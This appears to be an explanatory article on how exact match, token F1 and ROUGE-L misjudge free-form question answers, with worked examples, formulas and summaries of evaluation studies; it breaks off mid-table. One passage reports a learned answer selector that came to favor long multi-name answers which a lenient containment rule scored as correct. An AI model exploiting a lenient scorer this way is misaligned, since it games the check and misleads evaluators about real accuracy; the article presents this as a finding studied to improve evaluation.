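# How exact match and ROUGE-L misjudge free-form answers scored against several gold answers

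## How do exact match and ROUGE-L turn a free-form answer into a score?

Researchers use benchmarks to track progress in question answering, the part of natural language processing that deals with systems replying to questions in ordinary language. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions, each with one or more gold answers, or references, that people wrote or approved. A scoring program compares the system's reply, called the candidate answer, with the gold answers and returns a number. For years the usual programs have compared strings. Exact match gives one point if the candidate is identical to a gold answer and zero otherwise. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for words that occur in both texts in the same order. Both are lexical metrics, meaning they depend only on shared words or characters.

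String comparison is best suited to systems that copy a phrase out of a document. A system writes a free-form answer in its own words, rather than copying it or picking it from options, so many different strings can be right. Asked why a man was late, one person writes "his train broke down" and another "trouble on the railway", and most questioners would be content with either. Evaluators would like to measure answer equivalence, which holds when the candidate would serve the questioner at least as well as a gold answer does. Lexical metrics stand in for this by assuming that output closer to what a person wrote is better, an assumption that *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (2025) describes for the neighbouring field of summarisation.

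People also answer the same question differently, which is one reason benchmarks collect several gold answers. NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, has two per question, both written by human annotators. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) points out that such answers typically differ in form from the passage that supports them. They are also short, averaging 4.73 words according to *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019), so a single different word changes the score a good deal.

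### Exact match and token F1

The standard definitions of both scores come from a benchmark without free-form answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text that the worker highlighted in the passage. The designers listed easier scoring as one benefit of this restriction and said that free-form answers are harder to evaluate. They also collected at least two more answers to each question held back for testing, partly to make the evaluation more robust and partly to measure how well people do.

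The scorer first cleans up both texts, a step known as normalisation. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* lower-cases the text, deletes all punctuation, removes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and closes up the leftover spaces. It changes nothing else, so "twelve" and "12" remain different strings, as do "lost" and "missing". Deleting punctuation can also create a mismatch, because "s-block" becomes "sblock" while "s block" stays two words.

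Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the normalised candidate equals any normalised gold answer, and 0 if it equals none. Token F1 is more forgiving. It treats each text as a bag of words and ignores their order. If the candidate has *n* words, the gold answer has *m*, and they share *k* (a repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both), then

- precision = *k*/*n*, the fraction of the candidate's words that the gold answer also contains;
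- recall = *k*/*m*, the fraction of the gold answer's words that the candidate also contains;
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2*k*/(*n* + *m*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low unless both are high. A Stanford University course handout shows how strict exact match is with the candidate "Einstein", which scores 0 against the gold answer "Albert Einstein". Token F1 for the same pair is 2 · 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67.

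Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people by the same rules, taking one worker's answer as the candidate and the other workers' answers as gold. People reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the misses came from inessential words, as when one worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match therefore rejected 23% of the human answers, even though the workers were all copying from the same paragraph and had been told to choose the shortest span that would do. Free-form answers aren't copied from a shared paragraph, so their wording can vary more.

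Containment match is a looser version of exact match that accepts a candidate if a gold answer occurs anywhere inside it. With the gold answer "1995", the candidate "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails exact match and gets a token F1 of only 0.25, but it passes containment match.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 to compare machine-written summaries with human-written ones. The "R" stands for "recall". ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, so the version that weights precision and recall equally is the same as token F1, apart from the clean-up. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "A B C D" and "A C B A D" have two longest common subsequences, "A B D" and "A C D",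 both of length 3.

Writing LCS for the length of that list, again with *n* words in the candidate and *m* in the gold answer, ROUGE-L has precision LCS/*n* and recall LCS/*m*. Their harmonic mean simplifies as it did for token F1:

ROUGE-L = 2 · LCS / (*n* + *m*)

The score runs from 0, for no word in common, to 1, for identical texts. The LCS can't be longer than the number of shared words, so ROUGE-L can't exceed token F1 on the same pair of cleaned-up texts. Any difference between the two scores comes from shared words appearing in a different order.

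Precision and recall need not count equally. With a weight β, the general formula for ROUGE-L is (1 + β²) · LCS / (*n* + β²*m*). At β = 1 this is the balanced score, and as β grows it approaches pure recall, LCS/*m*. The early ROUGE package reported only recall. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) explains that the summarisation contests of the time fixed the length of a summary, so precision added little. Without a fixed length, recall alone is a poor guide, because extra words can raise the LCS but never lower it. Later versions of the package therefore also output precision and the combined score, which weights the two equally by default.

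*rouge.py* (Vedantam, 2015), a short program for scoring image captions, departs from that default by setting β to 1.2, which gives recall more weight. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, traced the value through the program's version history and concluded that it was a mix-up, because 1.2 is a customary setting for a different ROUGE metric. The program still became the most popular ROUGE package for both captioning and reading comprehension.

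The slip matters because it can change a score by more than the average gap between leading systems. Grusky scored one simple news summariser under several common settings. Using β = 1.2 raised its ROUGE-L by 1.21 points out of 100, and stemming, which reduces words to their stems so that "cutters" matches "cutter", raised it by 1.31. The average gap between the five leading systems on the same task was 0.53. Of the 2,834 papers in Grusky's review, 5% listed their ROUGE settings. These measurements are for summaries, and the shifts would differ in size for five-word answers, but a ROUGE-L score reported without its settings is hard to compare with other scores.

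### Scoring against several gold answers

When a question has several gold answers, question-answering evaluations usually score the candidate against each one and keep the maximum. The SQuAD script does this for exact match and token F1, then averages the maximums over all questions. Evaluations keep the maximum because a reply that agrees with one acceptable answer is acceptable, so its differences from the others should not lower its score.

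According to Lin, versions of the ROUGE package before 1.5 averaged scores over the references, and averaging remained the default afterwards. Version 1.5 added the option of keeping the best match, which Lin recommended for machine translation and for questions that ask for a definition, since there "matching a single reference translation or definition answer is sufficient". Lin preferred the average for summaries. Anyone who runs the original package on free-form answers with its default settings is thus using a rule that Lin thought better suited to summaries. The documentation of Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* lets users choose between "avg" and "best". Grusky notes that many other packages cannot handle more than one reference.

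Vedantam's program instead finds the highest precision and the highest recall over all gold answers separately, then combines the two. The precision may come from one gold answer and the recall from another, so the result can differ from the candidate's score against any single gold answer.

### How the scores reached free-form answers

Researchers adopted exact match and ROUGE-L for answers in a system's own words because the metrics were already available, not because they had carefully chosen them for the task. *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) treats free-form answers as a separate category and finds no consensus on how to score them. It reports that researchers commonly borrowed metrics from text generation, including ROUGE from summarisation and BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, from machine translation. The benchmarks it lists include MS MARCO, which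 has about a million questions from Bing search logs, some with several answers and some with none.

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) borrowed ROUGE-L and other metrics from text generation because its answers are generated text. It used both gold answers as references, and estimated human performance by scoring one against the other. Some later work on the same benchmark used ROUGE-L for more than grading. The model in *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* could only copy spans, so the researchers used ROUGE-L to find the span in the text most similar to each human answer, and trained the model to produce that span as the right answer.

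Exact match and token F1 came to free-form answers through open-domain question answering, in which the system gets a question and no passage. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, recount that the field took the SQuAD rules, along with much else, from reading comprehension. Systems later began writing answers instead of copying spans, but the scoring stayed the same. Choi, Yun and colleagues (July 2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, still name exact match and ROUGE as the traditional scores for systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. ROUGE also remains common in summarisation. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* reports that of 21 papers with "summarization" in the title at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational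 Linguistics, 71% used ROUGE.

### A worked example

Take a constructed case. A story tells how Cam wanted to slice a pizza, looked for the pizza cutter, failed to find it and used a large kitchen knife. The question is: why did Cam cut the pizza with a chef's knife? The benchmark has three gold answers:

- "he could not find his pizza cutter" (7 words)
- "the pizza cutter was missing" (5 words)
- "because his cutter was lost" (5 words)

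Suppose one system replies "He could find his pizza cutter". This is false and would not explain the choice of knife. To score it with ROUGE-L against the seven-word gold answer, a program fills in a table with the candidate's words down the side and the gold answer's words along the top. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts up to that point. If the row's word and the column's word match, the cell's value is one more than that of the cell diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, it is the larger of the values above and to the left. Cells beyond the table's edge count as 0.

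| | he | could | not | find | his | pizza | cutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **he** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **could** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **find** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **his** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **pizza** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **cutter** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom right cell gives the LCS of the full texts, which is 6. All six words of the candidate appear in the gold answer in the same order, and the column for "not" does not increase the LCS. Precision is 6/6, recall is 6/7, and ROUGE-L is 2 · 6/(6 + 7) = 12/13, or 0.92. The candidate shares only two words with each of the two other gold answers and scores 4/11, or 0.36, against each. The maximum rule takes the highest of these scores, so the false answer receives 0.92.

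The reply "No slicer turned up in the kitchen" is correct, but only one of its seven words, "the", occurs in any gold answer. That gold answer is "the pizza cutter was missing", which has five words, so the LCS is 1 and the score is 2 · 1/(7 + 5) = 0.17. ROUGE software commonly keeps articles, but SQuAD normalisation would remove "the" and reduce the score to 0.

A third system gives a longer answer, "He used the chef knife because he looked for his pizza cutter but could not find it". This 17-word answer is also correct. It contains every word of the gold answer "he could not find his pizza cutter", but "his pizza cutter" comes before "could not find". An LCS must preserve word order, so it can include "he his pizza cutter" or "he could not find", but not both. Its length is 4, and the ROUGE-L score is 2 · 4/(17 + 7) = 0.33. Token F1 ignores word order, so all seven words count and the score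 is 14/23, or 0.61, after normalisation removes "the".

| Candidate | True? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He could find his pizza cutter | no | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No slicer turned up in the kitchen | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| He used the chef knife because he looked for his pizza cutter but could not find it | yes | 0 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Exact match gives all three candidates 0, which is correct for the false answer and wrong for the other two. A containment match also gives all three 0, because none of them includes a complete gold answer. ROUGE-L scores the false answer far above the others. Leaving out "not" changes only one word in thirteen, so it lowers the score only slightly, while different vocabulary or a longer sentence removes most of the score.

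Two other ways of scoring against several gold answers leave the ranking unchanged. A plain average over the gold answers gives 0.55 to the false answer, 0.06 to the slicer and 0.29 to the long sentence. Vedantam's formula gives 0.91, 0.17 and 0.37. The long sentence gains under this formula because its best precision comes from one gold answer and its best recall from the others. These sentences were written to produce the reversal, so they show only that it can happen. Finding out how often it does would require data.

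### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by having people judge a sample of candidate answers and comparing those judgments with the metric's scores. Choi and colleagues cite correlation with human judgments to support their proposed replacement for the older metrics. Two statistics are common in such comparisons.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of item pairs that the two sets order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. In the pizza example, a human judge would rank both correct answers above the false one, but ROUGE-L ranks both below it.

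Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges give the same verdict on individual items, beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One of the judges can be a metric if it marks each answer right or wrong. A graded score like ROUGE-L first needs a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. At a threshold of 0.5, ROUGE-L would mark the false pizza answer right and the two good ones wrong.

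Kamalloo and colleagues applied both ideas to the SQuAD scores. They took 301 questions from an open-domain benchmark, collected answers from 12 systems, and had two annotators judge whether each of the 1,490 distinct answers was correct, without knowing which system it came from. Kendall's tau between the human ranking of the systems and the ranking by exact match was 0.23; for token F1 it was 0.37. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.23 means that exact match ordered about 41 of the 66 pairs of systems the same way as the annotators and about 25 the opposite way. Chance alone would give 33 matches on average. This agreement is weak for a metric used mainly to rank systems, though the estimate is rough with only 12 systems.

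The human judgments also contain error. The two annotators, who also co-wrote the study, disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and no metric can agree with both of them on those. A third person settled the disagreements. The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.728, a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa that also works for more than two judges. The figures imply that the annotators would have agreed by chance about half the time: (0.864 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 0.728. Most of the disputed answers were to questions without one settled answer, such as what the corporate tax rate in Great Britain is.

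## How can a fluent but logically wrong answer earn a good score?

The false pizza answer scored 0.92 because ROUGE-L and token F1 give every word equal weight. Matching "the" in the gold answer raises ROUGE-L as much as matching "not", a surname or a year. But whether an answer is true often depends on a single word, such as a negation, a number, a name, or the word that sets the direction of a comparison. A fluent answer that gets only that word wrong is false, but it still scores well because it matches nearly all of the gold answer.

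If the gold answer is "the price rose by 12 percent", a system that replaces "rose" with "climbed" gives the same answer, while one that replaces it with "fell" gives the opposite answer. Both replies share five of the six words with the gold answer, in the same order, so both get a ROUGE-L of 5/6, or 0.83. Any score threshold that rejects the wrong reply therefore also rejects the correct one. Some later metrics give key phrases more weight, but ROUGE-L counts every word equally.

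### What one wrong word costs

The size of the error follows from the ROUGE-L formula, 2 · LCS / (*n* + *m*). Suppose the candidate copies all but one word of an *m*-word gold answer.

- If it replaces a word, both texts have *m* words and the LCS is *m* − 1. The score is (*m* − 1)/*m*, so a ten-word answer with one wrong word gets 0.9.
- If it inserts a word, such as "not", the candidate has *m* + 1 words and still contains the whole gold answer in order. The LCS is *m*, and the score is 2*m*/(2*m* + 1).
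- If it omits a word, the candidate has *m* − 1 words, all of which occur in the gold answer. The score is 2(*m* − 1)/(2*m* − 1).

| Words in the gold answer | One word replaced | One word inserted | One word omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Token F1 gives the same values as long as normalisation deletes nothing. Inserting "not" lowers the score least. It doesn't lower recall at all, because every word of the gold answer is still there, so recall-only ROUGE-L gives a perfect score to an answer that directly contradicts the gold answer.

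ROUGE-L penalizes the same mistake less when the gold answer is longer. If the gold answer is "Britain" and the system replies "Spain", ROUGE-L is 0. If the gold answer is "The United States won its independence from Britain" and the system gives the same sentence with "Spain" in place of "Britain", ROUGE-L is 7/8, or about 0.88, because the other seven words match. Those words only repeat information from the question, so the second answer is no more correct than the first.

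If the gold answer is "Ann is taller than Bob", the reversed answer "Bob is taller than Ann" gets a token F1 of 1 because it contains the same five words. ROUGE-L takes word order into account and gives it 0.6, since the longest common subsequence (LCS) is "is taller than". But ROUGE-L also penalises harmless changes of order. "Bob is shorter than Ann" means the same as the gold answer but scores only 0.4, because the LCS is just "is than".

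To test a metric, researchers often damage a correct text on purpose and check whether its score falls. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) lists several ways to do this for translations, all illustrated with changes to the sentence "John said he did not like the cake she baked". The variants get the following ROUGE-L scores, computed without stemming.

| Variant | Same meaning? | ROUGE-L |
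|---|---|---|
| "enjoy" replaces "like" | yes | 0.90 |
| "Mike" replaces "John" | no | 0.90 |
| John said he liked the cake she baked | no | 0.78 |
| John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made | yes | 0.53 |

The answer with a synonym and the answer with the wrong name get the same score. The sentence that drops the negation scores 0.25 higher than the faithful paraphrase, because the paraphrase changes more words.

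A low threshold lets nearly all such errors through. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, follows earlier work in using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 to count an answer as correct. At that threshold, replacing a single word can't make an answer of two or more words fail, since the lowest possible score is 0.5. In one of the study's examples, a model was asked how many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*. It replied "23 episodes" when the gold answer was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5 and passes. A ten-word answer with six wrong words would also pass, with a score of 0.4.

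### "Tip A" and "P is not equal to NP"

Normalisation can further inflate the score of a wrong answer. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ROPES, a benchmark of questions about cause and effect that usually offer two options. In the passage, a personal trainer gives several exercise tips. Tip A involves weight lifting and tip B does not, and the question asks which of them would not make skeletal muscle bigger. The gold answer is "tip B", but the system answered "tip A". Human raters gave that answer 1 out of 5, while its token F1 was 0.66.

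Two answers of two words each, with one word in common, should get an F1 of 2 · 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The candidate "tip A" scores higher because the scorer lower-cases it to "tip a" and then deletes the "a" as if it were an article. This leaves the one-word candidate "tip", which has a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/2, and an F1 of 2/3. ROUGE-L without article removal gives the expected 0.5, which is still high for choosing the wrong one of two options.

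Other ROPES questions have "test A" as the gold answer. The clean-up deletes the decisive "A" from the gold answer, so a system that replied only "test" would get a perfect exact match score.

Two SQuAD answers, "P is not equal to NP" and "NP is not equal to co-NP", show how word order and punctuation can affect the score. Both are claims in complexity theory, which sorts computational problems into classes by difficulty. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof of a "yes", and co-NP those for which it can quickly check a proof of a "no". The second claim implies the first, but the standard proof doesn't work in reverse, so neither answer can replace the other.

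Swapping the gold answer and the scored answer changes neither token F1 nor balanced ROUGE-L. SQuAD normalisation turns "co-NP" into the single word "conp". Each answer then has six words, and they share five ("NP", "is", "not", "equal" and "to"), so token F1 is 5/6, or 0.83.

The wrong answer's ROUGE-L score depends on whether the program splits words at hyphens. If it treats "co-NP" as one word, "NP" isn't part of the longest common subsequence (LCS), because it comes at the end of one answer and at the start of the other. The LCS is then the four words "is not equal to", and the score is 8/12, or 0.67. If the program splits "co-NP", the second answer has seven words and ends in "NP". The LCS becomes "is not equal to NP", and the score rises to 10/13, or 0.77.

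### How closely the scores followed human ratings in 2019

How much these errors matter across a benchmark depends on how many wrong answers resemble the gold answer, because ROUGE-L usually gives the others low scores. Chen and colleagues measured the overall effect for the systems of 2019. They trained existing question-answering models and collected 500 of their answers to questions from NarrativeQA, 500 from ROPES and 300 from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. They made the SemEval questions free-form by removing the options and using the correct one as the gold answer.

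The researchers left out every answer that matched a gold answer exactly. Two of them then rated the rest from 1 to 5 by how closely each captured the same information as the gold answer. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.747 and 0.962. They compared these ratings with the metric scores using two rank correlations, Kendall's tau and Spearman's.

| Benchmark | Answers rated | Score | Spearman | Kendall |
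|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 500 | ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| SemEval | 300 | ROUGE-L | 0.570 | 0.489 |
| ROPES | 500 | token F1 | 0.591 | 0.540 |

A correlation of 0.707 is respectable, especially as the researchers had removed the answers that lexical metrics get right by construction. This suggests that ROUGE-L was a fairly good guide to quality on ordinary NarrativeQA answers. It was a weaker guide on SemEval, where the gold answers often share no words with the passage or the question. Chen and colleagues concluded that lexical metrics would become less useful as benchmarks moved towards freer answers.

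ROPES comes closest to testing the one-word problem. Its answers are copied spans, which should suit token F1, but right and wrong options share words, as "tip A" and "tip B" do. About 400 of the 500 answers got the lowest human rating, and F1 gave many of them partial credit. Because the ratings are so lopsided, the correlation of 0.591 mostly reflects how F1 treated the remaining hundred or so answers, which makes it hard to compare with the other two correlations.

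The correlations with human ratings combine two kinds of error, scoring correct answers too low and scoring wrong answers too high. In one NarrativeQA example, the gold answers are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the system answered "two men". The men in the story are the dealers, so the raters gave the answer 5 out of 5, but ROUGE-L gave it 0. A metric that made only this kind of error would also correlate imperfectly with human ratings, even if it never scored a false answer too high. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need to test metrics on answers whose faults they know in advance.

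### Tests with deliberately wrong answers

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) built such a collection in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*. They sorted 8,827 answers to exam questions into eight classes and ranked the classes by correctness. Verbatim copies of the gold answer, equivalent answers and other correct answers rank highest, followed by incomplete answers, and then by invalid answers and those that contradict the gold answer or the premise of the question. A language model helped to write and label the answers. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of them and largely agreed with the original labels (kappa = 0.779).

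The researchers then took pairs of answers from different classes and counted how often each metric gave the more correct one the higher score. ROUGE-L did so for 55.35% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs that include a verbatim copy of a gold answer raise this figure somewhat, because the copy always scores 1 and ROUGE-L can't rank it below anything. In pairs of an invalid answer and a correct one that differed in substance from the gold answer, such as a different but acceptable list of three European cities, ROUGE-L scored the correct answer higher only 35.74% of the time. In pairs of an equivalent answer and an incomplete one, it scored the equivalent answer higher 23.21% of the time.

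Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because a pair counts as a success only if the better answer scores strictly higher, and short answers worded differently from the gold answers often tie at zero. Yotkova and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking of the classes is a design choice. Still, a metric that tracked correctness reasonably well would not perform below chance when comparing correct answers with invalid ones.

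Models rarely contradict the gold answer or the question outright, at least on exam questions. Yotkova and colleagues had annotators label about 1,000 answers from each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B). Only 3 to 8 answers per model contained such a contradiction. Another 91 to 206 were labelled invalid, the class for mistakes that fit nowhere else. An evaluator therefore has more reason to worry about plausible wrong facts than about contradictions.

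*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) uses language models to generate plausible wrong facts by damaging gold answers at six levels of severity. In its instructions for a benchmark of regional knowledge, level 0 is a faithful paraphrase and level 2 leaves out a detail. Level 3 swaps in a nearby town or shifts a date by a few years, level 4 replaces the main subject or object, and level 5 is a confident answer that is completely wrong. A good metric's score should fall steadily from level 0 to level 5.

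ROUGE-L tracked the planted damage only loosely. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.540 on MOCHA, a collection of rated answers to reading-comprehension questions. Its correlation with the planted damage was between 0.238 and 0.429, depending on the model and prompt used to create the damage. One possible reason is that ROUGE-L's formula penalizes a correct paraphrase that changes many words more than a false answer that changes only the name of a town. But the artificial data must also be noisy, because no metric in the study exceeded 0.525 on it, including several trained on human judgments. The test also mixes omissions with falsehoods, so it gives no separate figure for either.

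Studies of related tasks have found similar results. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2021 GO FIGURE study, which inserted wrong names, wrong pronouns and negated verbs into summaries. ROUGE-L scores sometimes rose as the number of errors increased.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) tested metrics on medical notes that software drafts from conversations between doctors and patients. One planted error swapped a single word to change the patient's recorded sex, and another moved a sentence from the doctor's assessment into the patient's history. ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, stayed nearly constant across the planted errors, and in one note with a moved sentence it didn't change at all. Deleting text at random lowered it by 0.081, so ROUGE-1 isn't simply insensitive on long notes; it responds to missing words but hardly at all to a wrong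 one.

Gharsallah and colleagues also damaged answers step by step, though to test other metrics. One example is a 76-word passage answering the question of whom the United States won its independence from. The mildest version moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5 and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.97 against the original. The most severe version gets 0.80, even though it has the wrong month, day and year, calls the holiday "an unofficial event" and says the colonies were freed from Spanish rule. Changing only "British" to "Spanish" would make the answer to the question wrong but lower the score only to 75/76, or 0.99.

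ROUGE can reward a wrong answer even where a single figure matters a great deal. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition in answering financial questions in several languages, which ranks entrants by ROUGE-1 on 256 questions and has a guideline of up to 100 words per answer. A 50-word answer that matches the reference except for a wrong profit figure would score 0.98, while an accurate answer in different words could score far less.

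Comparing meanings instead of words does not automatically remove the problem either. BERTScore matches words using numerical representations that a language model has learned. In *MedMeta* (2026), it gave medical conclusions drawn from negated evidence nearly the same scores as conclusions drawn from the real evidence.

### Does exact match escape?

Exact match rejects every one-word error above that remains after normalisation. "Tip A" is not "tip B", "23 episodes" is not "24 episodes", and an inserted "not" makes the strings differ. *CLEV* (2025), which compared ways of scoring free-form answers, reported false positives of 0 to 0.7% for exact match across its benchmarks. Some occurred because normalisation erased a distinction, as it would for "test A", and others because the gold answers were ambiguous or incomplete. An exact match is therefore fairly strong evidence that the final answer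 is right, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

Exact match also rejects correct answers that use different words, so many evaluators relax it to containment match, which brings back the problem of negation. If the gold answer is "guilty", the candidate "not guilty" gets full credit because it contains the gold answer. ROUGE-L would deduct something for the extra word.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, points out that the study's own scoring rule can accept wrong answers. The rule credits the reply "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold answer is Edward Hopper, because it checks only whether the name appears. It also accepts a candidate that occurs inside the gold answer, which helps with shortened names but would equally accept "guilty" for "not guilty".

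Tran's experiments give an idea of how often containment match credits a reply that doesn't endorse the gold answer. They test whether a chat model corrects a wrong answer after the user replies, in some conditions with the correct answer. Mistral-7B tended to repeat the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to reject it. On 200 trivia questions, containment match counted 49 wrong answers as corrected after the user supplied the gold answer. Tran then used a language model to identify the replies that did not endorse that answer, and removing them left 39.

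The gap was wider for stubborn errors, the 139 wrong answers that Mistral had already kept once when asked again. When the user's message presented the correct answer as a retrieved note, the share of repaired answers was 0.71 by containment match but 0.25 by reading the answers. When the user simply stated the correct answer, the shares were 0.72 and 0.55.

Containment match is poorly suited to these conversations because the model has just seen the gold answer and has a reason to mention it while disagreeing. A system that hasn't seen the gold answer will seldom mention the right answer just to deny it, but it may well list several possibilities, and containment match accepts the list if one of them is right.

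*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that retrieved documents and used a learned selector to choose among candidate answers. Both the training labels and the evaluation counted an answer as correct if it contained a gold name, and the selector came to favor long, sentence-like candidates that listed several names. With a Qwen model, the system scored 48.9 on the GRACE benchmark under this lenient rule and 19.2 under a strict one, while competing systems' scores changed by a few points. Of its supposedly correct answers, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain reader without the selector. The researchers recommend comparing answer lengths across methods and labeling training data with a rule at least as strict as the evaluation rule.

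## Why do short answers often score better than longer ones that are equally correct?

Exact match and ROUGE-L usually favor short answers because both lower a candidate's score for words that the gold answer lacks, whether those words are false, irrelevant, or true and helpful. Most gold answers are a few words long and chat models tend to reply in sentences, so a correct reply can fail just because it is a sentence. Containment match, by contrast, lets a system gain by writing more.

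*The Illusion of Progress* gives a typical case. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the gold answer is "1813", and the model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". This answer has twelve words and shares one with the gold answer, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 · 1/(12 + 1) = 2/13, or about 0.15. That is about half the study's threshold of 0.3, so a correct answer is marked wrong. This was the most common type of ROUGE error in the study. Exact match is stricter and would give 0 to both the full sentence and "in 1813".

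### How long can a correct answer be?

Suppose a candidate of *n* words contains the whole *m*-word gold answer in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is then *m*, so

ROUGE-L = 2*m* / (*n* + *m*)

The candidate reaches a threshold *t* when 2*m* ≥ *t*(*n* + *m*), which rearranges to

*n* ≤ *m*(2 − *t*)/*t*

At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, a correct answer can be up to 5.67 times as long as the gold answer and still pass, and at 0.5 it can be up to three times as long. Token F1 has the same limits, with length counted after normalisation.

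| Words in the gold answer | Longest passing answer, *t* = 0.3 | Longest passing answer, *t* = 0.5 | Longest passing answer, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 56 | 30 | 12 |

One-word gold answers, such as years and surnames, allow the fewest extra words. If the gold answer is "1813" and the passing threshold is 0.3, "It was published in 1813" has five words and passes with a score of 0.33. "The novel was published in 1813" has six words and fails with 0.29, unless the scoring program deletes articles.

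Under the same formula, an answer with one word replaced scores (*m* − 1)/*m*, while a correct answer that contains the whole gold answer plus *k* extra words scores 2*m*/(2*m* + *k*). The correct answer scores lower whenever *k* is greater than 2*m*/(*m* − 1), which is below 3 when the gold answer has four or more words. Three harmless extra words then lower the score more than one wrong word does. For gold answers of two or three words, it takes a few more. Against "24 episodes", the true reply "Season 14 of the show has 24 episodes" scores 0.4, while the false "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

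### Being too short costs as much as being too long

Choi and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a question about the capital of France. The gold answer is the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the candidate is "Paris". The LCS is one word and ROUGE-L is 2 · 1/(1 + 6) = 0.29, so the shortest correct answer fails at a threshold of 0.3. Because balanced ROUGE-L is symmetric, a candidate one-sixth the length of the gold answer gets the same penalty as one six times as long.

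ROUGE-L favors answers with about as many words as the gold answer. Short answers score better on most question-answering benchmarks because people wrote short gold answers for them. When the references are a paragraph long, longer answers tend to score better.

The effect also makes it hard to pick a threshold. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied methods for estimating how unsure a model is of its answers. Testing such a method requires labeling each answer right or wrong. Many researchers use ROUGE-L for this, so its length bias carries over into their results. Most of the earlier ROUGE-L studies listed in the paper used a threshold of 0.5, while two tried a range from 0.1 to 1. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.1 allows a correct answer to be up to 19 times as long as the gold answer, while a threshold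 of 1 allows no extra words.

Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers and compared them with the metrics. ROUGE-L scores depended heavily on length, and shorter answers scored higher. The score threshold that best matched human judgments varied with the benchmark and the wordiness of the answers, and a badly chosen threshold could give nearly every answer the same label. Tuning the threshold on short answers and then applying it to a wordier model therefore effectively changes the standard.

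### InstructGPT on 301 questions

The best-known measurement of this scoring penalty, by Kamalloo and colleagues, is now old. They tested 12 systems on 301 questions sampled from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people had typed into Google. Two of the systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT with different prompts. One prompt had no sample answers, and the other began with 64 questions and answers from the benchmark's training data, which showed the model what a gold answer looks like. The other ten systems searched for relevant passages and gave short answers. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

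| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
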